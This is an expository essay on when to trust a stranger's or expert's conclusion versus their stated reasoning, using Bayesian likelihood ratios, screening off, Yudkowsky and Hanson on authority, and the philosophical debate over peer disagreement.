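# Learning from a Stranger's Conclusions or from Their Reasoning

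## What a stranger's action, verdict and reasons each tell you

People learn much of what they know from others, by watching what someone does, hearing what they think, or hearing why they think it. Actions, verdicts and reasons are all evidence, but they differ in strength and can mislead in different ways. The question of whom to believe goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Philosophers now study this question under the heading of testimony, and economists study the related question of how people learn from each other's choices.

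A *conclusion* is what a person says they believe, given as a verdict ("It's unsafe") or a probability ("70%") without the grounds for it. *Visible reasoning* is the evidence and the inferential steps that a person shows to others in support of a conclusion. *Reasoning Transparency*, a guide Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2017, starts from the question a reader brings to any analysis: "How should I update my view in response to this?" A bare conclusion omits information the reader needs to answer that question, such as how confident the author is in each claim and whether the claim is based on a careful reading of several studies or only a vague impression from conversations.

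*Deference* means moving one's belief toward another person's conclusion because that person holds it. The EA Forum's *Epistemic deference* adds that a person can defer while ignoring the other's reasons, or even while finding them unpersuasive. The extreme case has an exact definition. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes someone who defers completely to a weather forecaster, so that for any probability x the forecaster might announce,

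P(rain | the forecaster's probability of rain is x) = x.

Someone who defers completely to a weather forecaster trusts the forecaster both to have the relevant information and to draw the right conclusion from it. Elga thinks such deference is rarely reasonable. A person who would believe a forecast of snow would take a forecast of raining eggplants as a sign that the forecaster had gone mad. Most deference is therefore partial, and it is hard to decide how much to change one's own view.

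That difficulty is worst with a *stranger*, someone whose reliability, information and motives the observer has little way to judge. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber and colleagues (2010) regard motives as the larger worry, because a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly and the speaker sometimes benefits from misleading the listener.

Philosophers disagree about whether a stranger's word alone can justify belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* contrasts hearing that your team won last night from a friend who is a reliable sports reporter with hearing it from a stranger. Reductionists hold that you need positive reasons to think a speaker reliable before you may believe them. That seems too strict, since a traveller can sensibly follow a stranger's directions to a hotel. Non-reductionists hold that you may believe a speaker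 unless something counts against them, and critics reply that this would permit believing any anonymous blogger. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) doesn't settle whether listeners have this default right, but points out how much depends on what they learn about the speaker. If a passer-by states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, it matters whether they are a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. If you sit in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone describes the passing traffic, you may believe them until you open your eyes and see that they are blindfolded.

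### Evidence in odds

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that uses probability theory to study how far an observation should change a person's belief, rather than whether the person may hold it. It treats belief as a matter of degree, from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A *prior* is a person's degree of belief in a claim before a new observation. The observation is *evidence* about the claim if its probability differs depending on whether the claim is true. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of that evidence and is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

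The rule for combining a prior with new evidence is simplest in odds. A probability of 20% is one chance for and four against, or odds of 1:4. Bayes' rule then reads

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds,

where the posterior odds are those a person should hold after the observation. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* works through a disease that affects 20% of patients and a test that comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. Odds of 1:4 become 3:4, and since three parts in seven are now "sick", the probability is 3/7, about 43%. A test that caught 60% of the sick and wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy would have the same ratio, so a positive result on it would count for exactly as much.

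### A stranger at the footbridge

Suppose you come to a footbridge and think there is a 10% chance that it is unsafe, so your prior odds are 1:9. A stranger is ahead of you, and you might learn from them in three ways. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the method.

In the first version, the stranger walks up to the bridge and turns back. Suppose people do this with probability 0.5 at a bad bridge and 0.4 at a safe one, where they might turn back because they left the stove on or are tired of walking. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, so your odds that the bridge is bad go from 1:9 to 1.25:9, and the probability rises from 10% to about 12%. You have learned almost nothing, because people turn back for so many different reasons.

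In the second version the stranger says "it's unsafe". Suppose the probability of that is 0.6 if the bridge is unsafe and 0.3 if it is safe, since some people distrust every footbridge. The ratio is 2, so the odds become 2:9 and your new belief is 2/11, about 18%. Salamon and Rayhawk explain in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* that a stated belief mixes what the speaker has observed with what the speaker thought beforehand, and a listener can't tell the two apart. "It's unsafe" might come from someone who has just inspected the cables, or from someone who has seen nothing and is nervous about heights.

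In the third version, the stranger says that the third plank gave way underfoot. Suppose the probability of hearing this is 0.3 if the bridge is unsafe and 0.01 if it is safe. The ratio is 30, so the odds become 30:9, and your probability that the bridge is unsafe rises to 30/39, or about 77%.

Counting bridges shows why the rule works. Suppose there are 1,000 footbridges like this one, 100 unsafe and 900 safe, with a stranger on each.

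| What you observe | Unsafe bridges where it happens | Safe bridges where it happens | Share that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger turns back | 50 | 360 | 50 of 410 (12%) |
| "It's unsafe" | 60 | 270 | 60 of 330 (18%) |
| "The third plank gave way" | 30 | 9 | 30 of 39 (77%) |

You update by discarding every bridge where the observation did not happen and looking at the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same procedure as zeroing and rescaling, in which you drop the possibilities that the evidence excludes and scale up the others in proportion.

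The stranger's report about the third plank is the strongest evidence that the bridge is unsafe, even though at an unsafe bridge you are less likely to get that report than the action or the verdict. Many unsafe bridges have a sound third plank and some other fault, such as a rusted cable. But the report is so specific that people would rarely make it at a safe bridge. The main exceptions are a prank and a single rotten board in an otherwise sound bridge. You can also check the report by looking at the plank, so it would be a poor lie, and you don't have to rely on the stranger's word for long.

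Scientists recognise this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the 1919 eclipse, when expeditions organised by the astronomer Arthur Eddington observed starlight bending around the sun as Einstein had predicted. The result surprised physicists and counted heavily for Einstein's theory because they had not expected it without the theory. Surprise alone is not enough to change the odds, though. If the stranger recited a poem, you would be very surprised, but your odds would stay at 1:9 because bad planks do not make people any more likely to recite poems.

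A bare assertion can be strong evidence if people would rarely make it when it was false. In *strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu recalls answering "Mark Xu" when someone asked for a name. Xu puts the prior odds that a person has that name at one to a million, generously, and guesses that the listener would afterwards have bet on it at 20:1. The answer therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 20 million, with no argument attached. Hardly anyone has a reason to claim falsely to be Mark Xu. A parody of the essay, *Weak Evidence is Common*, gives a counterexample in which someone asks whether you are evil and you answer "no". The likelihood ratio is below 2, because evil people would also say no.

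The plank story is strong evidence almost entirely because we put the chance of hearing such a story at a safe bridge at only 0.01. If the locals enjoy frightening hikers, and one stranger in ten at a safe bridge tells such a story, the ratio falls from 30 to 3 and your belief that the bridge is unsafe rises only to 25%. A reason that reports an observation is still testimony, so you depend on the stranger's honesty until you have looked at the plank yourself.

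Your starting point matters as well. A hiker who thought there was a 1% chance of danger would go from odds of 1:99 to 30:99, about 23%, on hearing about the plank, while one who started at 50% would reach 97%. They still disagree, even though both multiplied their odds by 30. Bayesians differ over whether either hiker's starting probability was wrong. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that is consistent with itself. Objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias, which roughly means spreading belief evenly unless there is a reason not to.

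A reason has another use that the first calculation does not capture. *Dangers of deference* (2022) observes that people who adopt an opinion by deference lack the detail that produced it, so they cannot revise it properly when new information arrives. Suppose a carpenter fits a new third plank the next morning. If you know that the old plank was the reason for the warning, you can see that much of the danger has gone, but if you know only "it's unsafe", you can't tell whether the repair is relevant.

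### When the verdict is worth more

A verdict can be stronger evidence than reasons. Suppose the first person on the path is instead a structural engineer whom you recognise as the bridge's inspector. She says "don't cross" and walks on without giving a reason. Engineers do not often warn people off sound bridges, so let the probability of her warning be 0.8 if the bridge is unsafe and 0.02 if it is safe. The ratio is 40, so your odds go from 1:9 to 40:9 and your belief that the bridge is unsafe rises to about 82%, higher than it was after the plank report.

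The second is a passer-by with a false theory that any swaying bridge is storing up energy in its joints until they burst. He explains it fluently and answers your questions without hesitation. Light footbridges sway whether they are sound or not, so he would have given you the same lecture in either case. If the probability of the lecture is 0.2 both ways, the ratio is 1 and your estimate should stay at 10%. But if you can't see the error, you may find his lecture more convincing than the engineer's two words.

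The engineer's verdict is strong evidence because you know about her training and inspections, which make her hardly a stranger in the sense defined above. In the earlier case, the evidence was strong because of the plank. A high likelihood ratio can come from what a listener knows about the speaker or from what the speaker says.

Courts have had to weigh these two sources against each other because police often act on tips. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an anonymous letter that police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received in May 1978. The letter said that Sue and Lance Gates, a couple, lived by selling drugs. It said she would drive to Florida on 3 May, and he would fly down a few days later and drive the car back loaded with drugs. The Court thought the letter alone was not enough for a search warrant, because it gave no sign that the writer was honest and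 didn't explain how the writer knew. But federal agents then watched Lance Gates fly to West Palm Beach and set off north by car the next morning. The letter had said Sue Gates would fly home, but she rode back with her husband. A judge still issued the warrant, and the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk.

The Illinois courts had thrown the evidence out under a rule that a tip must pass two separate tests, one for the informant's truthfulness and one for the basis of the informant's knowledge. The Supreme Court replaced these tests with a single overall judgement in which strength on one side can make up for weakness on the other. A magistrate may rely on an informant with an unusually good record who does not explain the basis of a tip, much as you rely on the engineer. An explicit first-hand description adds weight to a tip from someone whose motives are in doubt, as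 the plank does for the stranger. But the Court still said that a magistrate may not simply ratify "the bare conclusions of others", so a police officer's oath that a "credible person" has supplied reliable information is not enough. The ruling sets a legal standard and does not measure how often detailed tips turn out to be true. Court cases are a poor guide to that too, because disputes like this one mostly reach the courts when the police have found something.

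### Two questions that follow

In practice, these observations come together, as when the stranger turns back, says "it's unsafe" and tells you about the plank. If the stranger turned back and called the bridge unsafe only because the plank gave way, the action and the verdict add no further evidence, and your estimate should stay near 77%. Multiplying all three ratios (1.25 × 2 × 30 = 75) would count the same evidence three times and give odds of 75:9, or 89%. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) argues that a conclusion adds very little once the listener knows the reasons, provided that the listener can follow the argument.

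That proviso leads to the other question of what to do when the reasons are missing or the listener cannot judge them. Goldman's novice is in this position because he has no opinions about the subject that he trusts enough to test an expert against, and he lacks the time or ability to become an expert before he has to decide. If the engineer showed him her load calculations, he could not find a mistake in them or in the passer-by's theory of the joints.

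## Whether hearing the argument makes the speaker's authority irrelevant

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky makes the case with two pairs of speakers and a listener named Arthur. In the first pair, Barry is a famous geologist and Charles is a fourteen-year-old delinquent with a long arrest record. Each flatly asserts something counterintuitive about rocks, and Arthur gives Barry's statement a 90% probability and Charles's 10%. In the second pair, David and Ernie each make a surprising statement about physics and explain it. David gives a detailed explanation with references, while Ernie's takes several leaps of faith, and each says his explanation is the best he could give anyone. Arthur again assigns probabilities of 90% and 10%.

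Arthur then asks each pair for the missing information. Barry and Charles give full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out. David and Ernie turn out to have equal credentials, whether strong or weak. David remains much more credible than Ernie, but Barry is now at most slightly more credible than Charles. Someone who knows the whole argument has little left to learn from the speaker's authority, but would still want to hear the argument if they knew only the authority.

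This may seem odd, because the gap was 90% against 10% in both pairs. Yudkowsky explains it with a sprinkler that runs for ten minutes at a time and makes the sidewalk slippery for about nine of them. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the probability that the sidewalk is slippery is 90%. The sprinkler is on for a tenth of the night, so if you know only that it is night, the probability is 9%. If you know both, it is 90%, because night makes the sidewalk slippery only through the sprinkler. You can't work that out from the 90% and the 9% without also knowing how night and the sprinkler are connected.

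Yudkowsky puts authority and argument in the same kind of chain:

truth → good arguments → expert belief.

A true claim tends to have good arguments in its favour, and experts come to believe the claim because they notice those arguments. A listener who knows only that an expert believes the claim has to infer first that there is a good argument for it, and then that it is true. Hearing the argument lets the listener skip the first step.

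Reasoning backwards like this usually works, but not always. In *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, Roche discusses a counterexample from the philosopher Branden Fitelson. Someone draws a card from a full deck, and John knows which card it is. You learn only that it is black. This doubles the chance that John knows it is the ace of spades, which would give him conclusive evidence that it is an ace. But your own probability of an ace stays at 1 in 13, because you have also ruled out the two red aces. Roche proves that the backward inference is safe if the sign you observe never counts against the claim once you hold fixed whether the other person has the evidence. Expert opinion normally meets that condition. If the head of department has emailed that a meeting is tomorrow at 4:30, and a trusted colleague is sure it is today at 3:30, you should suspect that the colleague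 has seen a correction.

### Reichenbach's two conditions

One fact *screens off* another when, once you know the first, the second adds no evidence about the claim. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the idea in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, gives Reichenbach's two conditions. C screens off B from A if

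1. P(A | B) > P(A), so that B on its own raises the probability of A, and
2. P(A | B and C) = P(A | C), so that B makes no difference once you know C.

Suppose a detective finds a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene (B). The prints are evidence of guilt (A), but only because they suggest that the suspect was there. If the detective already knows that the suspect was there when the crime happened (C), the prints add no further evidence of guilt, and a lack of prints would not help the suspect either.

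Screening off can also occur in unexpected places, such as voting patterns. In the 2008 US presidential election, voters in Massachusetts were much more likely than voters in Alabama to choose Barack Obama. But Weatherson cites polls in which voters who supported abortion rights favoured Obama by a little under two to one in both states. Once you knew that a voter supported abortion rights, knowing which of the two states they lived in hardly helped you predict their vote.

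The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives an example closer to expert opinion. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. Once you know that the pressure has dropped, a storm is equally likely whether the barometer has fallen or is stuck. Yudkowsky's expert is similar, since the expert's opinion indicates the strength of the arguments as a barometer indicates air pressure. Some philosophers hold the reverse principle, that a person's judgement screens off the evidence behind it. Weatherson sets out to refute this view.

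### A case in numbers

Suppose you give a claim a probability of 50%. Evidence E turns up with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. An expert looks for E and believes the claim with probability 0.9 if E is there and 0.1 if it is not, so the expert sometimes misreads the evidence. These numbers, like the others below, are invented. The probability that the expert believes the claim is

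0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the claim is true, and

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 if it is false.

Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 500 are true and 500 are false.

| What you know | True claims | False claims | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert believes the claim | 370 | 130 | 74% |
| E is there | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| E is there and the expert believes | 360 | 90 | 80% |
| E is there and the expert disbelieves | 40 | 10 | 80% |

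Learning only that the expert believes the claim raises your probability from 50% to 74%, and learning only E raises it to 80%. Learning both also raises it to 80%, as Reichenbach's second condition requires, and it would stay at 80% even if the expert disbelieved the claim. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios would give 92%, which double counts the evidence, as with the plank.

The expert adds nothing here because the expert's slips are as common with true claims as with false ones. If a more careful expert believed with probability 0.99 given E and 0.01 without it, you would reach 79% on their word alone. But no expert who relies only on E can take you past 80%. Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *Hug the Query*, gives the general rule that you can never learn more from distant evidence than from closer evidence that screens it off. When the Wright brothers said that their plane would fly,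 anyone going by reputation would have trusted the physicist Lord Kelvin over two bicycle mechanics. Someone who could check the brothers' calculations would have cared much less about Kelvin's opinion, and someone who watched the plane take off would hardly have needed the calculations.

### When the expert knows something you don't

The result depends on the expert having nothing but E to go on. Suppose the expert has also looked for a second piece of evidence, F, which you can't see. F is as strong as E, and whether it turns up depends only on whether the claim is true. You have confirmed E. Given E, the expert believes the claim with probability 0.9 if F is there too and 0.5 if it is not. The probability that the expert believes is now

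0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 if the claim is true, and

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 if it is false.

The likelihood ratio for the expert's belief is 0.82/0.58, or about 1.41, which raises your odds after confirming E from 4:1 to about 5.7:1, or 85%. The ratio for disbelief is 0.18/0.42, or about 0.43, which would lower the same 4:1 odds to about 1.7:1, or 63%.

The expert's disbelief lowers your confidence by 17 points, while the expert's belief raises it by only 5, because you already expected the expert to agree (with a 77% chance, given E). If the expert disagrees, the chance that F is missing rises from 32% to 70%. So a good argument should persuade you less if someone who knows it, and who knows more about the subject than you do, is still not convinced.

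An expert's silence can also be evidence. Suppose that experts who believe the claim say so half the time, and that those who disbelieve it always keep quiet. If you hear nothing, your probability falls from 80% to about 77%. If believers always spoke up, silence would be as strong a sign against the claim as open disagreement, and your probability would fall to 63%. If experts kept quiet whatever they thought, you could learn nothing from their silence.

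If the expert showed you F, you could ignore the expert's opinion again, because with both E and F confirmed you would be at 94% whatever the expert thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about common causes. If two events share two causes, you would expect them to stay correlated when you know about only one of the causes.

Yudkowsky accepts that good authorities are more likely to know about any counterevidence that exists, and that hearing the evidence they did consider doesn't remove this advantage. If he and the physicist E. T. Jaynes made the same statement about Bayesian probability, he thinks you should trust Jaynes slightly more, since Jaynes had fifty more years of experience. But he thinks a stronger argument can easily outweigh this small advantage, and reports that he has an erratum in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority".

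### Hanson's objection

The advantage shrinks as you hear more of the expert's evidence. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments under the essay that full technical cases are rare, because only a few technical fields have an audience that can follow them, and people in those fields seldom bother to write them out. Even when someone seems to have written out a full case, he added, the stated arguments are often only a small part of what convinced them.

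If Hanson is right, an expert's disagreement can outweigh a good argument. Suppose E is the part of the case that fits into a lecture. The rest is evidence you haven't heard, which exists with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. The expert relies almost entirely on this evidence, believing the claim with probability 0.95 if the evidence exists and 0.05 if it doesn't. After the lecture, you think the claim is 80% likely to be true. That rises to 97% if you learn that the expert believes the claim and falls to 30% if you learn that the expert disbelieves it, even though you have heard a good argument for the claim and found nothing wrong with it.

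Another commenter pointed out a flaw in Yudkowsky's diagram, which uses "argument goodness" for both the arguments that led the expert to a belief and the argument the expert gives you. These are never exactly the same, even when the expert is honest about the reasons that produced the belief. Only the arguments that led the expert to the belief lie on the path from truth to belief. You hear a partial copy of them, which can only partly screen off the expert's belief.

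Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was surely right, but that people tend to trust authority too much when they could partly judge the arguments themselves. He added that even experts follow the herd and that errors in mathematics go undetected. He agreed that it is a mistake to believe a non-expert's plausible words over mathematics you can't understand, but still thought it generally wiser to rely more on argument wherever you can. This does not answer Hanson's objection, because Hanson had asked how often an argument is complete enough to replace the expert, and Yudkowsky's claim was about which mistake people make more often. A further comment in the thread expressed doubt that people lean either way overall.

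Peer review, where specialists have the whole paper to read, provides some evidence for Yudkowsky's side. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) asked researchers to review a paper and varied the author's name. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw only a prominent researcher's name, 48% of those who saw no name, and 65% of those who saw only a little-known author's name. These differences are far bigger than the slight edge Yudkowsky would give Jaynes. Some of the effect may be reasonable, since reviewers can't redo all the work and may trust an established author to have been careful. The groups may also have differed, because more of the invited researchers agreed to review when they saw the prominent name. But the argument was the same each time, so these specialists were clearly not judging it on its contents alone.

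A famous name can even be a bad sign about a paper's argument once a journal has accepted the paper. Yudkowsky points out that when you roll two dice, seeing the first doesn't help you predict the second until you learn their sum. If the sum is 7 and the first die shows 6, the second must show 1. A journal's decision is like the sum, because it depends on both the argument and the name. If all you know about two papers is that both were accepted and only one has a famous author, the other may have needed a better argument to get in, unless famous authors write better papers to begin with.

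### Experience that is hard to put into words

Yudkowsky also concedes that an expert may judge a step in an argument by intuitions you couldn't reproduce without the same thirty years of experience. The expert could then tell you everything they can put into words and still know more than you do.

Researchers can test this in medicine by comparing the signs a doctor recorded with the doctor's gut feeling. If the recorded signs make the gut feeling irrelevant, the feeling should not help predict which children are seriously ill once you know the signs.

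The results are mixed. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* describes a study in which doctors' sense that something was wrong was associated with serious illness even when their clinical assessment was not severe. If the doctors had acted on that feeling, they could have avoided missing two of six cases, but would also have raised 44 false alarms. The feeling contained information that the assessment lacked, but its common triggers were a history of convulsions, the child's breathing and a worried parent, all of which a doctor could have written down.

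A study of children with respiratory infections, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, points the other way. Gut feeling on its own was associated with hospital admission. The association disappeared after accounting for wheezing and recession, where the skin draws in around the ribs as a child struggles to breathe, so the stated evidence screened off the verdict. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling in recognition of serious bacterial infections* found gut feeling to be of limited value, especially when it came from junior doctors. The result for junior doctors fits Yudkowsky's view that a listener can't copy a speaker's experience, though gut feeling added little information, if any, in these studies.

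### A layperson, a trained outsider and a specialist

The calculations so far took it as certain whether E was there, but usually you have to judge for yourself whether an argument is any good. In the first case, where the expert relies only on E, suppose that a layperson finds the argument convincing with probability 0.7 if E is there and 0.6 if it is not, since a fluent speaker sounds persuasive either way. For a trained outsider, such as a statistician reading a medical paper, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. A specialist always judges correctly. The table gives the probability each should assign to the claim after finding the argument convincing, and the last row includes the unseen evidence F again.

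| Listener | Argument alone | And the expert believes | And the expert disbelieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 52% | 75% | 27% |
| Trained outsider | 68% | 78% | 38% |
| Specialist | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Specialist who can't see F | 80% | 85% | 63% |

For the layperson, hearing the argument screens off almost none of the expert's authority. The convincing argument is worth two points, and the expert's word would have given 74% without it. Yudkowsky agrees that to someone who can't process the argument, the speaker is "uttering mystical syllables", and whether to believe them depends a great deal on authority. One commenter pointed out that people are often poor judges of whether they know enough to follow a technical argument. A layperson may therefore think they belong in the second or third row.

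Hearing the argument only partly screens off the expert's authority for a trained outsider. The expert's agreement adds ten points and disagreement takes away thirty, because the outsider may have missed a flaw. Outsiders do best on a self-contained question, such as whether a calculation is correct. They do worse when the evidence is spread over a whole field, since they can check each step they read without knowing what is missing. A comment under the essay gives the example of global warming, where so many observations matter that, in the commenter's view, you would do even worse checking them yourself than choosing which authority to trust. Yudkowsky also acknowledges in *Hug the Query* that you sometimes have to judge the speaker because you lack the background, the time or access to private information.

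Hearing the argument comes closest to making the speaker's authority irrelevant when the listener is a specialist, above all in mathematics. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, argues that mathematicians require published proofs to be *transferable*, meaning that a relevant expert will be convinced just by considering the steps. A reader of such a proof does not need to know who wrote it. When they are not publishing, mathematicians will accept a result on an expert's word. *Transferable and fixable proofs* (2023) discusses a rival standard, on which a proof may contain mistakes as long as other experts could correct them without significant new mathematics. If journals really apply that standard, even a specialist has some reason to care how reliable the author is.

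Easwaran's main example is a method that is extremely reliable but not transferable. To find out whether a large number is prime, the Miller–Rabin test picks smaller numbers at random and runs a quick calculation with each. If the large number is not prime, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers would show this, so its chance of passing with ten random picks is at most 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million. An author who runs the test can therefore be almost certain of the result. A reader can check every calculation but still has to trust that the author chose the ten numbers at random, rather than searching for ten that would let a non-prime number pass.

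## Whether to set your own reasoning aside for someone else's verdict

In the earlier cases, an expert's disagreement mattered because the expert might have seen evidence that you had not, or because you could not judge the argument. The right response is less obvious when two people have seen the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill and add a 20% tip. Each works out the shares in their head, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. When they have disagreed in the past, a calculator has shown each to be right equally often, and neither is unusually tired or drunk tonight. Even philosophers who usually favour standing firm tend to agree that both friends should now think $43 and $45 about equally likely. They disagree about why, and about whether the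 same answer applies to harder questions.

The friends are *epistemic peers*. Elga counts someone as your peer on a question if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. Other philosophers define peers by qualities such as intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and familiarity with the evidence. You might think a friend is as clever and well informed as you are, but still expect her to be the one who is wrong when you disagree about politics. She could then be your peer on politics by the second definition, but not by Elga's.

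The friend's answer of $45 is *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how well someone has judged the evidence. It suggests that one of you has made a mistake, but it adds no information about the price of the food. Such evidence does not have to come from other people. In another example, Christensen imagines taking part in a placebo-controlled trial of a drug that damages people's algebra without their noticing. He has watched tapes of himself on the drug, heatedly defending answers that were plainly wrong. After taking a pill that has a 50% chance of being the drug, he should trust his answer to an algebra problem much less than usual, however clear-headed he feels and even if the answer is right. His taking the pill gives other people working on the same problem no reason to doubt their own answers.

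### The equal weight view

People often summarise Elga's *equal weight view* as splitting the difference, but his rule is about conditional probability. When you find out that an adviser disagrees with you,

your probability that you are right = your prior probability that you would be right, given a disagreement in these circumstances.

"Prior" means setting aside your own reasoning about the question and whatever you know of the adviser's. For a peer, the answer is normally one half. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin 2025) gives the example of two copy-editors who count the mistakes in the same articles. They agree on the right number 80% of the time and on a wrong number 10% of the time. They disagree the other 10% of the time, and each is right in half of those cases. Before they compare notes, each is 85% likely to be right. That rises to 89% (80/90) if they agree and falls to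 50% (5/10) if they disagree.

How confident you should be depends on the circumstances of the disagreement. If your friend can't think straight in the heat, and you would have expected her to be the mistaken one in 80% of your hot-weather disagreements, then on a hot day you should be 80% confident that you are right. Elga handles absurd answers in the same way. Suppose you calculate that each share of a modest dinner is $28, and your friend gets $280. Before doing the sum, you would have expected to be right in most disagreements where the other answer struck you as insane, so you should favor your own. But if she finds your $28 just as insane, and past disputes of that kind have gone each way equally often, you should be only 50% confident that you are right.

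Elga's main argument for the view is that favouring your own judgement has absurd consequences. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and nobody tells you the results. Each time you disagree about the winner, you are 70% confident that you saw it correctly. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70 of them, and you would conclude that you are the better judge without having checked a single result.

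The argument works only if you judge your friend's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Christensen calls this requirement *Independence*. It rules out replying, "The share is $43 and she says $45, so she must have made a mistake." A non-expert could use the same reply to dismiss any number of experts. You may still use facts about how you reasoned. Suppose you worked the sum out on paper, checked it repeatedly with a calculator and got $43 every time. Your friend seems to have done the same, but she says $45. Two people using such reliable methods almost never get different answers, so one of you is probably joking, lying or badly confused. You can rule that out more easily for yourself than for her.

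If clever friends disagree with you about most political and moral questions, equal weight seems to leave you with no opinions on them. Elga replies that you rarely count such friends as peers. Suppose Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls and whether rights are central to ethics. Since Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. If Ann set those questions aside, she would have too little left to judge Beth by. Elga grants that in practice this means deferring most to people whose views on related matters are like your own. That makes equal weight easier to accept, but it offers little help to someone whose whole outlook is mistaken.

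### Kelly's total evidence view

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant once people have formed opinions about it. He imagines two peers with the same evidence, which makes a claim 20% likely. One reads it correctly and says 20%, while the other misreads it and says 80%. The equal weight view implies that both should move to 50%, although only one of them made a mistake. On Kelly's *total evidence view*, they should weigh the original evidence together with the two opinions. The opinions roughly cancel out, so the evidence against the claim should keep both people below 50%.

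| View | The person who said 20% | The person who said 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 50% | 50% |
| Total evidence | Between 20% and 50% | Between 20% and 50% |
| Only the original evidence counts | 20% | 20% |

Kelly was once close to the position in the last row, but now rejects it. Suppose a mathematician finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to one colleague after another, and each independently declares it unsound. She should become less confident, because she can't be certain that she is the one who judged it correctly. The opinions of enough peers can outweigh the original evidence.

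Christensen agrees with Kelly about an outsider, who should end up below 50% after seeing the evidence and hearing both opinions. But he thinks the person who said 20% is in a different position, because her own opinion can't serve as a check on itself. If you do a sum and get 43, noticing that you got 43 gives you no further reason to believe it. So her only new evidence is the other person's disagreement, and nothing cancels it.

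Kelly's advice is also hard to follow, because neither person knows who read the evidence correctly. The one who said 80% thinks the evidence favours the claim, so if he tries to weigh everything, he will probably stay above 50%. Kelly could answer that he is describing what it is rational to believe, and that people can't always tell whether their own beliefs are rational.

### Do judgments screen evidence?

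Weatherson traces the dispute to a principle about screening off. Suppose a sensible juror concludes from the evidence that a defendant is guilty. Her judgment is itself some evidence of guilt, for her as for anyone else who hears about it. But she can't count both the evidence and her judgment, since she made the judgment only because of the evidence. If "judgments screen evidence", as Weatherson puts it, the evidence adds nothing once she counts her judgment. The alternative is that evidence screens judgments, so her judgment adds nothing once she counts the evidence, just as Yudkowsky thinks an expert's opinion adds almost nothing once you know the argument.

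Weatherson argues that the equal weight view depends on judgments screening evidence, meaning that once a person knows the judgments, the evidence behind them adds no further support. Suppose one juror thinks the defendant is guilty and another, a peer, thinks the defendant is innocent. If the first juror has only the two judgments to go on, they balance and she should be undecided. If she can also use the evidence, it breaks the tie in favour of guilt. She could even use it to conclude that the other juror has misjudged this case and is not a peer after all.

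Weatherson then argues that judgments do not screen evidence. One of his objections starts with a doctor who becomes less confident in a prescription after learning that they have been awake for 36 hours. He reasons that if evidence about a doctor's state can lower confidence, it should also be able to raise it. He imagines Helen, a doctor twelve hours into a shift, when doctors in the story tend to be too cautious. Helen thinks that a patient in some discomfort should probably get 100 micrograms of a drug. But that dose would be harmful on some realistic explanations of the symptoms, which further tests would rule out. If her judgment replaced the medical evidence, she ought to correct it for excess caution and give the drug without testing, which Weatherson thinks would be terrible medical practice. As an objection about belief, though, the case is weaker than it looks, because Helen could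 become slightly more confident and still order the tests if a harmful dose would be much worse than a delay, as it may well be.

Weatherson's more serious objection is a regress. If the juror's judgment replaces the evidence, she then has to judge what that judgment supports. Her new judgment replaces the old one, and so on, so she never has any evidence left to use.

One solution is to allow only judgments that you would still make after learning that you had made them. Weatherson objects with the example of a baseball fan who knows he is a little overconfident. When he gives a team a probability of x, the right figure is x + sin(2πx)/50. If he starts at 75%, he should correct it to 73%. But the same correction then takes him to 71%, then 69%, and so on towards 50%. The correction leaves only 0%, 50% and 100% unchanged, yet a much stronger team plainly deserves a high probability below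 100%.

Another way out is to let your first judgment replace the evidence, but let no later judgment replace the first. Weatherson sees no reason to stop there rather than at the evidence itself. If you know that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit, you should believe that it holds four pieces of fruit because of what is in the basket, whatever your track record at arithmetic.

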